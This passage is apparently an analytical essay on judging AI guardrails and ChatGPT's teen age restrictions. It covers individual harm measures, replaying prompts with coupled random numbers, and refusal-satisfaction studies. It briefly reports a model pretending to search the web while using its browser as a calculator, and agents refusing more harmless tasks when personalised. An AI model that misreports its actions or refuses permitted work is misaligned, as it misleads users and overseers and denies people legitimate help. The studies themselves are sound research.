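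The crisis-message tables show why additivity is necessary. The high-harm table is the no-harm table with 25 users who are well either way and 25 who are unwell either way replaced by 25 whom the message helps and 25 whom it harms. The totals don't change, so the swap can't be detected from the trial. But if each user harmed counts as heavily as w users helped, the swap changes the message's score by 25 − 25w. This is zero only when w is 1, which makes the loss additive.

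The same test shows why a majority count is identifiable for yes-or-no outcomes but not for graded ones. Suppose a safeguard would lower one user's outcome from 3 to 1 and leave another's at 2, so that one user loses. If we swap the two users' outcomes under the safeguard, the first falls from 3 to 2 and the second from 2 to 1. Two users now lose, although the marginal distributions are the same. A score based on the average change is unaffected, because the total loss is two points in both cases.

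With three or more options, an additive loss can express some concerns that no ordinary loss can. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention until trial. The judge may regret detaining somebody who would have committed no crime under supervision. That penalty depends only on what would have happened under supervision, so an experiment with supervision can show how often it applies. An ordinary loss for detention depends only on what happens under detention, so it can't include the penalty in a way that works for every population. But an extra penalty for crimes that release causes and supervision would have prevented isn't additive, because it depends jointly on the outcomes under release and supervision.

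One useful exception is when outcomes are yes or no and each option is at least as good for everyone as the one before it. Every loss can then be written in additive form, and a trial shows exactly how many people need each option to do well. But this assumes that moving to the next option never harms anyone, which a provider worried about harm can't take for granted.

### The average effect on the worst-affected

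Kallus proposes measuring harm by the average effect on the worst-affected fraction α of people. Finance has long used the same measure for investment losses, under the name "conditional value at risk" (CVaR). For individual effects D, the definition is:

CVaR = largest value over b of [b + average of min(D − b, 0)/α]

On a continuous scale, CVaR at level α is the average of all effects at or below the α-quantile. Unlike a quantile, it reflects how much the people in that range lose. If 10 users in 100 lose 50 points each from a safeguard and the rest gain, CVaR at 10% is −50. If those 10 users lose 500 points each instead, it is −500.

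CVaR also avoids circles. Kallus notes that it is "coherent", which means, among other things, that the CVaR of two changes combined is at least the sum of their separate CVaRs. So if moving from A to B and moving from B to C both have a CVaR of zero or more, moving from A to C does too. Quantiles lack this property. In the TB example, with outcomes scored from 1 to 6 and ranks preserved, the worst-affected third of patients lose two points on average at each step around the circle, so a hospital using CVaR would reject every step.

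Decisions based on CVaR still depend on the default. CVaR is never higher than the average effect, so it can't approve both adding a safeguard and removing it unless nobody is affected. But it often rejects both, which leaves the default in place.

The dependence between outcomes matters at least as much for CVaR as for a quantile. Kallus illustrates this with jointly normal outcomes. For a safeguard that raises the average by 0.2 standard deviations, his formula and the matching one for the quantile give:

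| Correlation between outcomes | 10% quantile of effects | Average effect on worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| 0 | −1.6 | −2.3 |
| −1 | −2.4 | −3.3 |

For any pair of marginal distributions, CVaR is highest when ranks are preserved and lowest when they are reversed. A provider can therefore calculate both limits from these two couplings, without searching for a lopsided one as it must for a quantile. In this example, CVaR at 10% can be anywhere from −3.3 to 0.2.

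The fixed minimax-regret rule again becomes a threshold for the average effect if outcomes are normal with equal spreads. The threshold is 1.27 standard deviations for the worst-affected quarter, compared with 0.83 for the lower quartile. Very few safeguards would meet it, so CVaR is probably more useful as a warning alongside the average than as a condition for approval. Kallus mostly presents it that way. Cui and Han suggest it as a criterion for allocating treatment. They also suggest using the average effect on people who would do badly without the treatment, which also depends on the joint distribution.

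With yes-or-no outcomes, CVaR depends only on the average effect and the share harmed. The formula in Kallus's paper on the share harmed has a sign error in its last term. It should be:

CVaR = max(−1, −(share harmed)/α, 1 + (average effect − 1)/α)

The published formula has a minus sign after the second 1. For the crisis message, with an average effect of 0.05 and α at 10%, it gives a CVaR of 10.5, although no individual effect can be greater than 1. The corrected formula gives 0 for the no-harm table and −1 for the high-harm table, matching the averages taken directly from the tables.

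## Guardrails across deployments: replaying the same prompts

These criteria would be easier to apply if a provider could observe both outcomes for the same case. It can't do that with people, but a company that sells access to an AI model can come close by running the same prompt with and without a guardrail. Here the unit is a deployment, meaning one customer's application (such as a shop's help desk), and the outcome is whether the model's response is good.

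### Running each prompt both ways

Suppose a deployment gets four equally common types of prompt, and the model always responds to a given type in the same way:

| Prompt type | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | Good | Good |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | Good | Bad |
| Request for help with a scam | Bad | Good |
| Attempt to extract private data | Bad | Good |

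Half of the responses are good without the guardrail and 75% are good with it. From these totals alone, the yes-or-no formula would put the share harmed anywhere between 0 and 25%. Replaying the prompts shows that it is exactly 25%, so in this example the worst case is the true one. The provider also learns which prompts the guardrail spoils, and could get every response right by switching it off for those. (Kallus's condition for an exact answer holds here, because the prompt type makes both outcomes certain.)

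Developers already compare versions of a model this way. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the same quantity as the share harmed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares warning signs that might predict flips without a full replay, and finds that none works best across all six updates it examines. The flips weren't simply the questions on which the old model was least confident. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale and its successor chose the howler monkey.

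*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the same measure to a method that is closer to a safeguard. The method lets a model decline unanswerable questions about images, while limiting how many previously correct answers the model loses by declining. This limit is like the caps on harm discussed for job counselling, except that the developer can count the harm directly.

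OpenAI replays real conversations on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next response. They compared models rather than guardrails, to forecast how often the new model would misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

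The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any difference between the replay and the original conversations had to come from the replay software, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. A provider testing a guardrail should therefore rerun the prompts both with and without it, instead of comparing a replay with the original responses.

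### When responses vary between runs

Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can get a good response one time and a bad one the next. Suppose a prompt gets a good response 90% of the time, with or without the guardrail. The provider can measure both rates precisely by running the prompt thousands of times. But each user gets only one response, and the guardrail could still turn a good response into a bad one in anywhere from 0 to 10% of cases.

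Running the prompt once each way and counting the flips doesn't resolve this. On average, 9% of such pairs (0.9 × 0.1) would have a good response without the guardrail and a bad one with it. The provider would find the same 9% if it ran the prompt twice without the guardrail, so a raw count of flips can make a guardrail that does nothing look harmful.

Turning off a model's random sampling doesn't guarantee that it will give the same response to the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers gave a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the likeliest token, and got 80 different responses. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City. The responses differed because servers process requests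 in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and affects how the arithmetic is rounded. Software that avoids this made all 1,000 responses identical, but in a speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Sharing the random numbers

Another approach is to keep the randomness but use the same random numbers in both runs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use this to ask what a model would have written if an earlier word had been different. The token probabilities alone can't answer that, because different ways of drawing from the same probabilities give different answers. They therefore choose one way, called Gumbel-max:

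chosen token = the token t with the largest value of log(p_t) + u_t

Here p_t is the probability of token t, and u_t is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. Using this distribution ensures that each token t is chosen with probability p_t. A replay reuses the same values of u_t. If a token was chosen the first time and its probability has risen relative to that of every other token, it is chosen again.

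Small changes can still have large effects. In one example, a model writes a sad story about Captain Lyra. Changing the name to Maeve and reusing the same random numbers produces a story that starts the same way but ends happily. A guardrail that adds one line of instructions could likewise change much of a long response.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share random numbers between different models. This changes only how the responses pair up, and each model still gives every response with the same probability as before. They prove that when a prompt has just two possible one-token responses, the model with the higher success rate never does worse than the other on a shared draw. For the prompt with a 90% success rate both ways, the choice of pairing gives:

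| Pairing of the two runs | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 9% | 9% |
| Opposed | 10% | 10% |

The opposed pairing draws one number between 0 and 1 for both runs. The response without the guardrail is good if the number is below 0.9, and the response with it is good if the number is above 0.1. All three pairings produce the same success rates, so no amount of replaying can show which is right. Sharing random numbers is therefore a choice of coupling. In this simple case, it also gives the lowest share harmed that the success rates allow, so a provider that reported this figure would be presenting its guardrail as favorably as possible.

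The sampler is software, so there is a fact about what it would have produced with the same random numbers. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses Gumbel-max by default. But a provider could change what would have been produced by switching samplers, without changing how often anyone gets a good response, so it's hard to see why a customer should care about that fact.

The choice of coupling is harmless when the provider wants only the average effect, which is the same under all of them. The provider can then pick whichever gives the most precise estimate:

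variance with independent runs = variance with shared numbers + 2 × covariance of the two shared-number scores

In the 90% example, the variance of the difference falls from 0.18 to zero. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare two small Llama models on computer science questions, and up to 75% fewer for very similar models. This reduction disappears when the models are very different.

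A deployment's rate of good responses is also an average, so a provider can estimate the guardrail's effect on each customer's rate without knowing the coupling. It can then calculate a quantile of these effects across customers, whereas for individual people it could only bound the quantile. The quantile could still rank three guardrails in a circle, as it did the TB treatments. Even if a customer's overall rate improves, some of its users may get worse responses.

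Rankings based on something other than averages can depend on the coupling. The figures below come from an example by Corvelo Benz and colleagues with three models, but they could equally describe three guardrail settings. A setting's win rate is how often its response beats a rival's, averaged over both rivals and two equally common prompts.

| Setting | Good responses, prompt 1 | Good responses, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, independent | Win rate, shared numbers |
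|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Ranking by win rate puts C first and A last when the runs are independent, but A first and B last when they share random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some models' apparent advantages in existing rankings may therefore be due to randomness. But a win rate also ignores losses. Wins minus losses gives the order A, C, B in both cases, because for each pair of settings it equals the difference between their averages.

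### People react and remember

A user who meets a refusal may rephrase the question, give up or try another service. The user's later messages in the recorded conversation are then no use, because they reply to a different response. Williams and colleagues discard them and call their method a single-turn approximation. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting the model's behaviour, and whether a guardrail harms a user may depend much more on what the user does next. Replay therefore gives the share of responses that the guardrail harms, which may be quite different from the share of users it harms.

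To study users, a provider could use a crossover design, giving each user both versions in random order. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) explains that each user then serves as their own baseline, and that the estimate of the average effect becomes more precise if behaviour in the two periods is positively correlated.

The main difficulty is carryover, which *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines as the effect of an earlier treatment on later outcomes. Many trials leave a gap between treatments to make carryover less likely, according to *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023). A drug may wear off during this gap, but a user may still remember that the chatbot refused to help, or how to get around the refusal.

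Even without carryover, the two outcomes are from different times. Someone who is well in a week without the guardrail and unwell in a week with it might have become unwell anyway, just as a prompt can get a different response on a second run. Switching the guardrail on and off many times would give a better estimate of its average effect on that person, provided the effect is stable, but the person would also have more earlier periods to remember, which could increase carryover.

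### Eight ratings from each person

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate eight chatbot responses each, 3,840 in total. Participants used four chatbots, each covering a different kind of risky topic, and asked each one two questions. They played someone with a harmless motive for one question and a harmful motive for the other. For example, a participant might ask how vaccines work while playing a medical student, or while playing someone writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines ineffective.

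Each chatbot answered one question fully and held back on the other, in one of four styles. The least familiar style is "partial compliance", which gives vague general information without mentioning a refusal. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7, and full answers averaged 5.52. The table shows how much lower the other responses scored:

| Response | Average change in satisfaction | Least share of ratings lowered | Change, harmless motive | Change, harmful motive |
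|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | 57% | −3.94 | −2.95 |
| Refusal with explanation | −2.68 | 44% | −3.16 | −2.21 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.74 | 45% | −3.01 | −2.47 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | 23% | −1.56 | −1.25 |

The second column of figures follows from the first if we ignore sampling error. No rating can fall by more than 6 points, so an average fall of 3.45 means direct refusal lowers at least 57% of ratings (3.45/6).

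The eight ratings from each participant can show who gives high scores in general, but not whom a refusal bothers, because nobody rated the same question both answered and refused. The chatbots refused some participants only when the motive was harmful, and the others only when it was harmless. Each participant's full answers and refusals therefore also differed in motive, and comparing the two for the same motive means comparing different people.

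Zheng and colleagues report only average ratings, but each participant rated all four styles of refusal with the same kind of motive. Each style was rated on a different topic, and the topics always came in the same order. If topic and order matter little, the individual ratings could show roughly how many people prefer partial compliance to direct refusal.

They also conclude that refusals annoy people more when the motive is harmful, but the last two columns of the table show that every style of refusal lowers satisfaction more when the motive is harmless. Those columns add up the regression coefficients for each combination of motive and response. The paper's conclusion relies on the separate coefficients, which have no unique values because the regression includes a variable for whether the chatbot held back on the harmful questions, and the other variables already determine it.

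Satisfaction also doesn't fully measure whether a guardrail is worthwhile, because it leaves out people the user might hurt with the help of a full answer. The participants played a role and read one prewritten response to each question, so the study can't show whether real users would come back after a refusal.

### When only one deployment can have the guardrail

Some guardrails need scarce resources, such as staff to review flagged responses. Suppose a provider can cover only one of two deployments. On some common scale of benefit, the guardrail's effect on X is between 0.4 and 0.6. Its effect on Y, a new customer with few prompts to replay, is between −0.1 and 0.9. Without the limit, the fixed minimax-regret rule would cover both. With it, the choice depends on what the provider compares its decision with:

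| Deployment covered | Worst result | Largest regret against unlimited ideal | Largest regret against best feasible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The unlimited ideal covers every deployment that would benefit. Covering X has a regret of up to 0.9, because Y could miss a benefit of that size. Covering Y has a regret of up to 0.7, because X could miss a benefit of 0.6 and Y could suffer a harm of 0.1. The provider therefore covers Y. Comparing each option with covering neither gives the same choice, since covering neither has a regret of up to 1.5, which covering Y reduces by 0.8 and covering X by 0.6.

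The best feasible choice covers at most one deployment. The regret from covering X is then at most 0.5, reached when the true effects are 0.4 for X and 0.9 for Y. The regret from covering Y can reach 0.7, when the effects are 0.6 for X and −0.1 for Y. The provider now covers X because its maximum regret is smaller, and X is the choice under maximin too.

The feasible benchmark seems better for this decision because it compares the provider's choice only with options the provider could have taken. The regrets under the unlimited benchmark also don't reflect how reliable the benefit to X is. They would still be 0.9 and 0.7 if the range for X were 0 to 0.6. But the unlimited benchmark can help with deciding whether to pay for more reviewers, since it shows that a provider covering only X may be forgoing a benefit of up to 0.9.

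Here too, the provider can lower its largest regret against the best feasible choice by randomising. Covering X with probability 7/12 and Y otherwise reduces it to about 0.29. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a similar result by Manski for treatments with missing data.

With more deployments, the provider's choice can depend on a deployment it doesn't cover. Suppose the effect is between 0.5 and 0.6 for deployment A and between 0.2 and 1.0 for B. The largest regret, measured against the best feasible choice, is 0.5 for covering A and 0.4 for covering B, so the provider covers B. If deployment C is added, with an effect between 0 and 1.0, the largest regret for B rises to 0.8, because C might have gained 1.0 while B gained only 0.2. The largest regret is still 0.5 for A and is 1.0 for C, so the provider switches from B to A, even though the ranges for A and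 B haven't changed.

For longer lists, *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) gives a general method for choosing a fixed number of items. Applied to guardrails, the method assumes that the chosen deployments benefit as little as possible and the others as much as possible, then compares the selection with the best one of the same size. The shortfall is the selection's largest possible regret, and a computer can efficiently find the selection that minimizes it.

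A provider might prefer the simpler rule of estimating the effect on each deployment and covering those with the largest estimated effects first, until capacity runs out. Sunada and Izumi (2025), in *Optimal treatment assignment rules under capacity constraints*, show that this kind of rule works well in large samples if the aim is the highest average outcome. If the aim gives extra weight to the worst case, for instance because the people who will get the treatment may differ from those in the trial, the rule is generally not optimal, and a Bayesian rule that also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates does better. When Sunada and Izumi applied both rules to data on school vouchers in Colombia, the rules chose the same pupils when the aim was the highest average outcome but different pupils when it gave weight to the worst case.

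## ChatGPT's protections for teenagers: allocating a safeguard under uncertainty

OpenAI can restrict as many ChatGPT accounts as it likes, but it often doesn't know which accounts belong to teenagers, and it knows even less about which teenagers the restrictions help. When it is unsure of a user's age, it restricts the account.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out this policy and ranked teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom. The system went live in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the model predicts that the user is under 18, or if its prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT limits several kinds of content, including graphic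 violence, depictions of self-harm, extreme dieting advice and sexual, romantic or violent role play.

Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the normal version for years may suddenly get the restricted one. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how an adult can have the restrictions removed. The user sends a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, to Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

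In August 2026, the restricted version became ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists new features such as homework reminders that steer students towards a tutoring mode, and extra alerts to parents about eating disorders. The chatbot is also not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Parents receive alerts only if their account is linked to their child's. But an OpenAI vice president quoted in Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026) said the aim was to make the product safe even without parental controls.

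### Errors in both directions

Some errors leave minors without the restrictions. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder cites this rate alongside a figure of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would classify about 12 million minors as adults, although the error does no harm when a teenager has given their true age.

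Other errors restrict adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version, including one who would rather cancel than send a selfie. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcements how often this happens. Even a fairly low rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. If the system restricted 88% of 100 million minors and 10% of 900 million adults, the teenage version would have 88 million minors and 90 million adults.

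Age verification mostly corrects cases where an adult was put in the restricted version, because that adult has a reason to prove their age and a 15-year-old with an adult account does not.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports the main outside test of the system. Testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some of ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the system never moved any of the accounts into the teenage version. If the system missed only 12% of such accounts, it would miss three in a row about once in 600 attempts. The testers were adults, so other signals may have pointed to an adult. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of restricting accounts when in doubt.

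### What the tests measured

The institute also ran the same mental-health prompts before and after the August launch, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The last column below applies the yes-or-no formula to the share of prompts that lost each feature.

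| Feature of the response | Before launch | After launch | Share of prompts that lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | 10 to 33% |
| Refers to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | 10 to 42% |
| Gives any crisis resource | 77% | 74% | 3 to 26% |
| Encourages talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | 0 to 6% |

For hotlines, the true minimum is above 10%, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and rose from 4% to 58% for prompts about substance use. The institute has both responses to each prompt, so it could count the losses directly, although some would be due to chance variation between runs.

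These changes may not be due to the teenage version. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September, as the Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges. More referrals aren't always better. The psychiatrists thought none of the 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them.

In a separate test of parental alerts, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer.

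The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s based on how the chatbot responded to testers. Nobody followed real teenagers to see how they fared. According to the summary page, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, though the institute says it has full editorial independence.

OpenAI hasn't filled that gap. Its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, now include tests of how the models handle sensitive prompts from under-18s. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentioned "promising gains in student performance" from tools like the tutoring mode, without giving figures, and promised to publish what it learns. The announcement contains no data on whether the restrictions make teenagers safer or happier. In October, the institute reported that OpenAI had published no safety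 data on individual features.

### Two different unknowns

OpenAI could in principle easily resolve its uncertainty about a user's age, because a valid ID shows whether somebody is 18. The only questions are how much checking IDs costs and who will accept it.

Even a perfect age check wouldn't show whether the restrictions help a particular 15-year-old. OpenAI lifts them when a user turns 18, so comparing users just before and just after that birthday might give a reasonable estimate of the average effect at that age, although other things also change at 18. The comparison still wouldn't show which users the restrictions help or harm.

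The restrictions may not suit some teenagers. Some may want to write fiction about violence, and others may move to a less careful chatbot when ChatGPT won't discuss something. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) raises the latter risk about uneven age checks. One of the institute's test characters was a suicidal 14-year-old girl with an abusive father. Alerting her father could be dangerous for her, although the institute counts the missing alert as a failure, which it would be for most families.

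### Is the safer default maximin?

OpenAI describes restricting uncertain accounts as "the safer route", which sounds like maximin. Whether maximin supports it depends on what we score. Here is an invented example for one account whose user could be any of three people:

| User | Result without restrictions | Result with restrictions | Effect of restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | −1 | −1 |
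| Teenager they suit | −10 | −2 | +8 |
| Teenager they don't suit | 0 | −3 | −3 |

If OpenAI compares results, the worst is −10 without the restrictions and −3 with them, so maximin favours restricting the account. If it compares effects, the worst is −3 with the restrictions and 0 without them, so maximin favours leaving the account unrestricted. The recommendations differ because harm to a teenager without the restrictions counts as −10 when OpenAI compares results and as 0 when it compares effects.

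Minimax regret avoids this ambiguity because regret compares the two options for the same user. The largest regret is 3 from restricting the account and 8 from leaving it alone. Minimising the largest regret therefore means restricting the account or, if OpenAI is willing to randomise, restricting it with probability 8/11.

But all of these calculations ignore how common each kind of user is. Suppose OpenAI checks the ages of a random sample of uncertain accounts and so learns how many belong to minors. It still doesn't know how many minors the restrictions suit, which could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Using the effects above, the totals for 100 accounts are:

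| Minors among 100 accounts | Total effect if restrictions suit 40% of minors | Total effect if they suit 80% | Maximin on effects | Minimax regret | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −76 | −32 | Off | Off | On |
| 25 | −40 | +70 | Off | On | On |
| 50 | +20 | +240 | On | On | On |

With 25 minors, for example, the 75 adults lose 75 points in total. If the restrictions suit 10 of the minors, those 10 gain 80 points and the other 15 lose 45. The net effect across all 100 people is −40 points.

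The safer default agrees with minimax regret in the last two rows but not in the first, where the restrictions do more harm than good even if they suit most minors. OpenAI could defend the default there by valuing teenagers' safety more highly. The average gain for a teenager whom the restrictions suit would have to exceed 12 points in the better case and 27 in the worse one, instead of 8. That weight isn't outlandish if the restrictions save a teenager's life and the harm is that an adult is refused a role play, but most teenagers whom the restrictions suit presumably gain much less.

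Verification makes the default easier to justify. In the row with 25 minors, suppose that 60 of the 75 adults prove their age, losing 0.2 points each, and the other 15 stay restricted. The adults then lose 27 points instead of 75, and the total ranges from +8 to +118. The restrictions now pass under every rule, although OpenAI has learned nothing about which teenagers they suit. The benefit of verification shrinks if adults find the check so intrusive that they leave.

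The first row also resembles giving the restrictions to everyone, since minors make up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's users. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore quoted by Koh, proposes making youth safety filters the default for all users. This would protect minors who pass for adults, and Zhang argues that harmful conversations affect adults too. If the filters helped enough adults, the loss of 1 point per adult would be wrong and the result could change.

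OpenAI's ranking of safety above privacy and freedom helps weigh a restriction's effects on the adults. It doesn't help weigh the effects on the teenagers, because if a restriction protects one teenager and drives another to a worse chatbot, the safety of both is at stake.

### When severe harm is rare

The quantile criterion approves a safeguard if the chosen quantile of individual effects is at least zero. This is a poor way to judge these restrictions if their main purpose is to prevent rare disasters. In a hypothetical trial, 0.2% of teenagers come to severe harm without the restrictions and 0.1% with them, so the restrictions prevent severe harm to 1,000 teenagers in every million.

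A user does well if they avoid severe harm, so p0 is 99.8% and p1 is 99.9%. The yes-or-no formula gives:

- Share harmed: from 0 to min(99.8%, 0.1%) = 0.1%
- Share helped: from 0.1% to min(99.9%, 0.2%) = 0.2%

At least 99.7% of teenagers are therefore unaffected, so almost every quantile of the effect is zero. The τ-quantile can't be negative when τ is above 0.001, because at most 0.1% are harmed, and it can't be positive when τ is 0.998 or less, because at most 0.2% are helped. Between those values it is exactly zero, however the two outcomes depend on each other.

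Here the difficulty isn't partial identification at all. We know the quantile, and it tells us nothing useful:

| Change in severe harm | Average effect | Share harmed | Share helped | 25% quantile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | +0.1 points | 0 to 0.1% | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Stays at 0.2% | 0 | 0 to 0.2% | 0 to 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | −0.1 points | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0 to 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

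The criterion can't distinguish between a safeguard that halves severe harm, one that has no effect, and one that doubles it. Cui and Han's rule would approve all three, because it turns a safeguard on when there is a tie. Ranking them by average effect gives the correct order.

The average also supports the first safeguard for somebody who is moderately averse to causing harm. In the worst case it harms 0.1% of teenagers and helps 0.2%, so its benefits outweigh its harms as long as harming one teenager counts for less than helping two.

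A common but minor downside makes the problem worse. Suppose the restrictions also annoy 30% of teenagers, which lowers the outcome for each of them by 1 point, and preventing a severe harm is worth 1,000 points. Annoyance subtracts 0.3 points per teenager on average and the drop in severe harm adds 1 point, so the average effect is +0.7. But the 25% quantile is now −1, because more than a quarter of teenagers are slightly worse off. A provider using that quantile would reject the restrictions even if preventing a severe harm were worth a million points.

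Choosing a very low τ doesn't fix the criterion. At τ = 0.0005, the quantile in the original example is either −1 or 0, depending on the coupling, and neither value reflects the severe harms prevented. With τ above 0.999, the quantile would always reflect the benefit, but the provider would then approve almost anything that helped more than one user in a thousand.

### The same response can be safe for one user and not another

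Age is only a rough guide to who needs protection. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented client profiles with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with one of the profiles.

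| What the rater knew | Typical rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5 (safe) |
| Low-vulnerability user | 5 to 6 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4 for health, about 5 for money |
| High-vulnerability user | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

Telling the chatbot more about the user helped only a little. When the prompt included up to five facts about a highly vulnerable user, the rating rose from 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The facts people said they would probably mention were mostly those that professionals considered relevant, so users' choice of what to mention doesn't fully explain the remaining gap.

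The exact scores may be inaccurate because Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the AI rater against human experts. The scores also measure how risky the ordinary answers are, not how much a restriction would help. A vulnerable user might do even worse with a vague answer. The same method could compare restricted and unrestricted answers for each profile to inexpensively identify groups worth studying in a trial.

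Adapting to the user can also have drawbacks. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents a short biography of the user. The agents generally did less damage on harmful tasks, but they also refused more harmless ones. Prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards could cancel the protective effect, so this kind of caution may hurt honest users most.

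### A trial that followed people up

The UK AI Security Institute has run a trial that comes closer to what OpenAI would need, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot had instructions that emphasised safety, whether it gave specific advice and whether it had personal information about the user. About 95% of participants answered questions again two to three weeks later.

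Of those who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, yet their wellbeing at follow-up was no better or worse than that of the people who had talked about hobbies. The safety instructions did not detectably change how often the chatbot produced harmful advice. This is weak evidence that such instructions don't work, since potentially harmful advice came up in only 22 people's conversations, or 0.96% of the total. An automatic filter replaced those responses before anybody saw them. Everyone had the filter, so the trial doesn't show its effect.

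Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the averages hid harm to individuals. In every group, about 6–8% of people had symptoms of depression or anxiety that had become clearly worse or had crossed a clinical threshold. As with Nextdoor's filter, equal totals don't rule out individual harm. If exactly 7% deteriorate after either kind of conversation, discussing a problem could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 7% of people. The quantile of individual effects is again zero for every τ above 0.07 and up to 0.93.

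The results don't transfer easily to teenagers in a crisis. The participants were adults from the general population who had a single short conversation, and the researchers avoided the intensive use that has caused the most concern. But the trial shows that it's practical to measure people's wellbeing before a conversation with a chatbot and to follow up with nearly all of them weeks later.

### A trial OpenAI could run

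Randomly removing protections from known 13-year-olds would be hard to defend. OpenAI could instead randomise accounts whose users' ages it can't confidently predict, giving one group the full restrictions and the other a lighter version. Both groups would keep crisis referrals and the block on sexual role play, because some of the users would be minors. OpenAI could also randomise the order in which known teenagers get new features. It introduced the August features gradually, so randomising the order would not have delayed protection overall.

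Age verification could easily bias the comparison. If only adults in the restricted group have a reason to prove their age, and OpenAI drops those who do from the results, that group will contain a larger share of minors than the other. OpenAI should therefore analyse everybody in the group it assigned them to, even those who later get the restrictions lifted. It should also invite random samples from both groups to verify their age on the same terms, so that it can estimate the effects on minors and adults separately.

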